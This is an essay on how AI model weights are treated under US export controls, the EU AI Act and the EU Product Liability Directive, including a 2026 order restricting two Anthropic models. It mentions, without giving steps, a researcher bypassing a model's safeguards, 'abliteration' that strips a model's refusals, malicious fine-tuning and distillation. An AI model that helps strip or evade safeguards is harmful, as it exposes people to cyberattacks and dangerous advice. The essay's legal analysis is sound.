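The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which limit exports of physical goods, software and technology from the United States. BIS defines a program as a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, either in a form a computer can execute or convertible into one. This is very close to Moor's definition of a program. But BIS defines software as any collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", so a program on a disk is software even if the person holding the disk can't alter it.

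Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and it may take the form of blueprints, formulae or tables. Weights could plausibly count as either software or technology. They resemble a program because a computer processes them, and they resemble technology because they are a table of numbers that a rival would need to build the same product.

How weights are classified matters most for foreigners inside the United States. An export is normally a shipment or transmission out of the country. But under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company also exports technology or source code if it reveals either one to a foreigner who is already in the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rule leaves out object code. For example, if a Californian company shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer who works there on a temporary visa, the law treats this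 as an export to Brazil. Giving her only the compiled program is not an export, although emailing it to São Paulo would be. A company may therefore need a licence before its own foreign staff can see weights if the weights are technology, but not if they are object code.

The BIS term "user-accessible programmability", which helps to define what counts as a robot, resembles Moor's second condition. It means a facility that lets a user insert, modify or replace programs. Unlike Moor, BIS counts replacing a program and doesn't count rewiring the machine. The definition also excludes the "entry of parameters", so a user who loaded newly trained weights into a machine might not be programming it. In any case, the term describes what a machine allows its users to do, not whether a particular user has the skill to do it.

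Material that is already public is mostly outside the regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, unclassified software or technology is no longer covered once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download and share, seem to meet this test easily. A licence that forbids military use, as Meta's did, is a harder case, though it restricts how people use a copy more than whether they may share it.

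BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirmed that the export rules don't cover published material, though one commenter had called internet posting a loophole. Another commenter noted that the definition of "published" doesn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws dealt with such cases. A thief who posted a company's secret weights could therefore be prosecuted, but it isn't clear that the export rules would still cover the copies.

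The exclusion has exceptions for some published encryption software, which is still controlled, and BIS still treats a printed book of encryption source code differently from the electronic version, the distinction that interested Colburn. Files for making a gun are also still controlled if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. Weights are similarly ready to use, since anyone with a suitable engine can run them, but § 734.7 contains no exception for them.

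Publication therefore takes weights outside the export rules, and it also makes them software for people outside the developer who can retrain a copy. The export rules don't depend on who can retrain the weights, so a published model that only a few companies can retrain is as free of export control as one that a student can adapt on a laptop.

### The control on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS imposed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models for the first time. It created a category called 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software has the letter D, so BIS classified the weights as technology rather than software.

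The category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which BIS regarded as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The licence requirement was worldwide. To see how high the threshold was, we can use a common estimate that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

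6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

which is less than a hundredth of 10²⁶.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by relabelling the last part of the training. The rule also reached some weights produced abroad with controlled American chips. According to a note reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, these include weights somebody has further trained or modified, so a foreign company couldn't escape the controls by changing a controlled model. In Moor's view, the model would have been software for a company that could retrain it, but the rule treated the retrained model as the same controlled technology.

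The rule didn't control open weights. A developer might therefore need a licence to copy its secret weights to a server in another country, but not to publish them for anyone to download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains the exemption by saying that weights can't be contained once they are public. That is a good reason not to try to control copies already in circulation, but it doesn't explain why the developer should be free to publish the weights in the first place, when control would still be practical.

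A better explanation may be that requiring a licence to publish raises free speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it was rescinding the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In August 2026 the entry for "model weights" in the regulations' definitions still referred readers to 4E091.

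### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both abroad and in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

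The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could turn the model into a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

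Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter used an "is informed" requirement, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to users from a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and the letter didn't identify any use by military intelligence. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

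The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. His letter said that a licence would no longer be required for exports of the model to them, "including deemed exports and reexports". Reddie observes that the department still treated access as a possible export even as it granted permission. On 1 July Anthropic restored both models after agreeing to additional safeguards.

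*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes from the reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. This may be right, but the added safeguards suggest another explanation. If officials wanted Anthropic to fix a fault, they had less reason to keep the order once the company had fixed it.

The order didn't distinguish between people who could change the weights and people who could only use them. The weights were hardware for an ordinary customer, who couldn't change them, but some of the foreign employees who lost access may have been able to retrain the models. Moor's distinction would have been of little use to the officials, because a criminal who wants help with an attack only needs to run the model.

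### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein says the government might have been trying to control the weights, certain dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

He thinks the weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

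The second possibility depends on the broad definition of technology. If a cyberattack tool is export-controlled, an answer explaining how to build it could count as information necessary for its development, and sending that answer to a foreigner could be an export. *Harvard Law Review* objects that the letter listed the two models rather than any kind of answer, and didn't identify which controlled tools the answers might help to develop. Answers that nobody has requested don't exist yet, so a customer has at most potential access to them. This theory would also justify only a much narrower order, because translating a menu, for example, doesn't produce controlled technology. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough.

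The third possibility is the most important for hosted models in general. The case against treating access as an export is simple, at least for foreigners inside the United States:

1. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code.
2. A release must reveal the technology or source code to the foreign person.
3. Sending prompts to a hosted model and reading its answers doesn't reveal its weights, architecture or code.
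4. So access to a hosted model is not a deemed export.

The first two premises come from the government's rules. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release requires an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of it in speech or writing. In its 2016 commentary, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" isn't one. Hosting a model looks like a service, and BIS added that, with narrow exceptions, the regulations don't control services as such.

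Rozenshtein offers further evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The bill would have been unnecessary if the regulations already covered such use. This isn't proof, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about existing law.

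The government's best reply is to dispute the third premise by pointing to **distillation**, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. If a foreign company can acquire much of Fable 5's ability this way, access seems to give away what export controls are meant to protect. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models.

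*Harvard Law Review* compares distilling a model to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled person can recover something like the source code from a compiled program, though this is slow and difficult, and the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make handing over object code one.

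This comparison understates Anthropic's case in one respect, because the Brazilian engineer has the whole compiled program on her machine, while a customer of Fable 5 has only some answers. But the comparison doesn't help with customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For a customer in Paris, Anthropic has to argue instead that only the model's answers crossed the border.

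Distillation produces another model that answers similarly but has its own weights, so the original's weights remain secret. This supports Anthropic's legal position, but it won't reassure an official who worries about what the copy can do. Even if large-scale distillation should count as a transfer of technology, that would justify controls on people who send suspicious numbers of questions, not on someone who asks ten a day, which is too few to distil a model.

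In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, presents a more practical case for the government. Export controls have long applied to intangible technology, and Loveless thinks it prudent for officials to stop an export first and settle the technical questions later if they believe foreigners could gain dangerous abilities. But this argument works only if there was an export to stop. Even when urgency justifies acting before the facts about a jailbreak are clear, the regulation must still cover the transaction.

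*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might also rely on the exclusion for published material, because so many people used its models. This defence seems weak. The public received the models' answers, not the models themselves, and Anthropic could hardly argue both that its customers never obtain the technology and that it has already made it public.

American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which is an argument for using sanctions law rather than export law to restrict hosted models. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", a limit that export law lacks. Legion Legaltech, a company which sued over the order on 23 June, has argued that this protection applies to Fable 5. The same hosted model may therefore be a service under the sanctions statute or informational material exempt from it, and it may not be an export under export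 law.

The table compares the export rules with Moor's definition, on the assumption that the weights are a program. The first three rows are for a model that the government has placed under export controls.

| Foreign person | By Moor's definition | Under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in the US who can read closed weights but not alter them | Hardware | Probably a deemed export |
| Customer of a hosted model who can't fine-tune it | Hardware | Disputed |
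| Customer who can reliably fine-tune her own version of a hosted model | Her version is software | Disputed, for the same reasons |
| Downloader of published weights who can retrain them | Software | Outside the rules |

The employee has probably received an export despite being unable to modify the weights, while the rules don't apply to the downloader, who can modify them freely. Fine-tuning doesn't obviously change a hosted model's legal status, because the customer still doesn't see the weights. But if Congress decided to control remote access, it would have a reason to consider fine-tuning separately, since a customer who can weaken a model's safeguards may be more dangerous than one who can only ask questions.

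### What export controls can do after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. But he argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning points that a technology must pass through and that a government can supervise.

Computing power is an obvious candidate because published weights are easy to copy, but the largest models need many advanced chips to run and more to retrain. A government that restricts the sale of these chips can make such models hard to use or change, though it can do little about a model that runs on a laptop. In Moor's terms, such a control can keep weights from becoming software for someone who already has the file. Some buyers will still get the chips, as the smuggling networks that Gomes describes show.

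Weights could also be controlled before publication, while a company still keeps them secret, through BIS's rules on passwords and decryption keys. If a hacker uses a stolen password to copy controlled technology, BIS holds the hacker responsible for the release, not the company that stored it. BIS (2016) also requires permission to pass on a key if the sender knows that this will release controlled technology or software without the necessary licence. Under this rule, unlike the rules on deemed exports, a release of software includes object code. An insider who sends a foreign buyer the key to an encrypted weights file can't avoid the rule by saying that he never sent the weights.

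American export controls are less suited to open models from other countries. In 2026 some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. In September Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had warned against broad restrictions on open models.

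A rule on exports from the United States can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own weights. The US government could try to penalise American companies that host or use those weights, but that would be closer to an import restriction.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates developers that place models on the European market. It applies whether they publish the weights or keep them on their own servers, so European regulators don't need to decide whether a customer's access is an export.

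The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on how to use the model. It must also release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it.

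This exemption is the closest that any of these laws comes to Moor's definition, because it requires that people be allowed to modify the model. Moor's definition requires that they be able to. A hobbyist without a suitable computer can't modify a trillion-weight model, even if its licence allows her to. The translation firm can modify its model, but its licence forbids this.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The exemption exists because published information makes a model more transparent, but publication doesn't make a very capable model less dangerous. The model with 8 billion weights was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold, so the exemption applies if its developer publishes it under a suitable licence. A developer that publishes a model trained with a hundred times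 as much computing has to meet all the duties, however easily other people can modify it.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an open licence. They exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require large companies to obtain a separate licence. Weights can therefore function as software for thousands of people who download them and still not qualify for the open-licence exemption.

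### When a modifier becomes a provider

The same guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model. The Act places most of its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the developer that puts it on the market. If every modification created a new provider, a dentist who paid for an adapter might have to prepare technical documents for regulators. The Commission therefore decided that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

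For the model with 8 billion weights, the line is a third of 7.2 × 10²³, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, which is a substantial dataset for most purposes. This takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

To cross the threshold, the company would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, which is a third of the original amount and 50,000 times the size of the smaller job. If it repeated that job every month and regulators added up all the runs, it would take more than 4,000 years to become a provider.

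If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tuning job is still almost 7,000 times smaller than that.

A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification, unless the model has systemic risk. For example, the company would have to document its own additional training but not the original developer's. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

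The indicative test is a reasonable way to identify companies that have in effect trained a new model, but a poor way to identify dangerous changes. Under it, nobody becomes a provider through abliteration, which removes a model's refusals without any further training, or even through the unusually long attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which was 600 times below the threshold.

Removing safeguards arguably meets the underlying standard even if it falls far below the numerical threshold, because the threshold is only indicative and a model that no longer refuses to help with a cyberattack may well pose a significantly different risk. But a regulator who took this view would be holding people to a standard that the published number gives them every reason to think they have met.

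There is also a case for keeping the threshold high. Most people who fine-tune a model do so for ordinary tasks such as translating contracts or answering letters, and treating them as AI developers would burden them heavily while preventing little harm. The duties would also do little about malicious modifications, since someone who publishes an uncensored model under a false name is unlikely to file the required documents. Rules on what people distribute and how they use it would make more sense for such cases than lowering the threshold for everybody.

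The guideline measures a change that somebody has made, whereas Moor's definition concerns changes that a person can make. Under Moor's definition, the weights may therefore be software even for a hospital that never alters them and so never becomes a provider of the model. The amount of computing is also a bad guide to how much control a person has. Training on 5 trillion carelessly chosen tokens could exceed the guideline's threshold and produce a model the trainer didn't want, while a skilled person with 100 good examples can get the change she intended.

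The Act has a separate rule for complete AI systems in high-risk uses, which doesn't involve computing. A company takes on the duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first may become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. Its responsibility would come from the new purpose, so the weights can remain hardware for the hospital.

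### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for things people use only for work.

The directive expressly makes software a product, and its preamble counts AI systems as software. This applies whether the software is stored on a device, accessed through a network or run as a hosted service. If a symptom checker tells a patient to ignore the symptoms of a heart attack, she can bring a claim whether the model was on the hospital's own server, on OpenAI's, or wired into a chip. Under Moor's definition, whether the weights are software or hardware may differ between these machines and from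 one party to another. The directive gives the patient the same protection in each case. This is sensible because she couldn't have changed the weights on any of them.

It is less certain whether a weights file on its own counts as a product. The preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book or "mere source code", is not a product. A developer that published only weights might argue that it had supplied information. The claimant could reply that weights are a program ready to run, as the UK Supreme Court held about a neural network in a different field of law. The dispute over whether weights are a program or data could therefore affect whether a claimant gets compensation. It is less likely to matter once a company has built the weights into a working system.

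The directive comes close to Moor's definition in treating the ability to change a program after selling it as important. Usually, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and this was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates. A company that hosts a model can change it at any time, so it remains liable for later defects of these kinds.

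Moor's definition and the directive can give different results for downloaded weights. By Moor's definition, the weights are hardware for the developer. Under the directive, being able to offer a correction may be enough for control, so a developer that knew of a dangerous fault and published no correction could be liable. But if the developer offers a correction and the owner doesn't install it, the preamble says the developer shouldn't be liable for the missing update.

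Giving up control of a product may spare a manufacturer some liability, but not all of it. Suppose the manufacturer of the talking blood pressure monitor, which has a model wired into its chip, closes the adapter memory. It can no longer supply updates, so perhaps it can't be liable for failing to supply them. However, it remains liable for any defect the monitor had when it was sold. If the monitor told patients from the first day to stop taking their medicine, the closed memory is no defence. A court might also decide that a medical device nobody can correct was defective from the start, since people are entitled to expect better.

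Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

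This test doesn't depend on the amount of computing used, unlike the Commission's guideline for the AI Act. A company that uses abliteration to remove a medical chatbot's refusals and sells the result could become a manufacturer after a few minutes' work. If the chatbot gives a suicidal patient instructions that the original would have refused, the company may have to pay damages. A modifier isn't liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect, but this limit will be hard to apply to a neural network, since a change aimed at one subject can affect answers about others.

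Read literally, the directive's condition about foresight could let someone who removes a model's safeguards escape responsibility because the original developer had been careful. OpenAI, for example, tested what gpt-oss would do after malicious fine-tuning, so its risk assessment foresaw such changes. Removing the safeguards might therefore not count as a substantial modification. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, for instance by asking whether the developer foresaw the particular change and its consequences, rather than only that somebody might tamper with the model.

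Under the directive, a manufacturer's control covers modifications it authorises or consents to as well as those it makes. When OpenAI accepts a customer's file for fine-tuning, trains the model on it and approves the result, it seems to have authorised the modification, so it could be liable for a defect that the customer's examples introduced. The tuned version is software for both OpenAI and the customer by Moor's definition, and the directive could also hold both responsible if the customer sells a product built on it.

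An open licence also permits modifications, but only in general terms. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. An open licence goes further by expressly allowing changes, so whether it amounts to consent is arguable. But it would be strange to hold that a developer controls modifications it doesn't know about and can't prevent.

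Finally, the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A research group that publishes a model for other researchers may benefit from this exclusion if its licence qualifies. A company that gives weights away while selling access to a hosted version has a weaker claim to it, because the free release may be part of its business. This distinction doesn't matter under Moor's definition, since a downloader can retrain the company's weights as easily as the research group's. If a manufacturer builds a non-commercial open model into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the model, and the research group is not. The manufacturer remains liable even if it lacked the skill to change the weights, which would make them hardware for it in Moor's sense.
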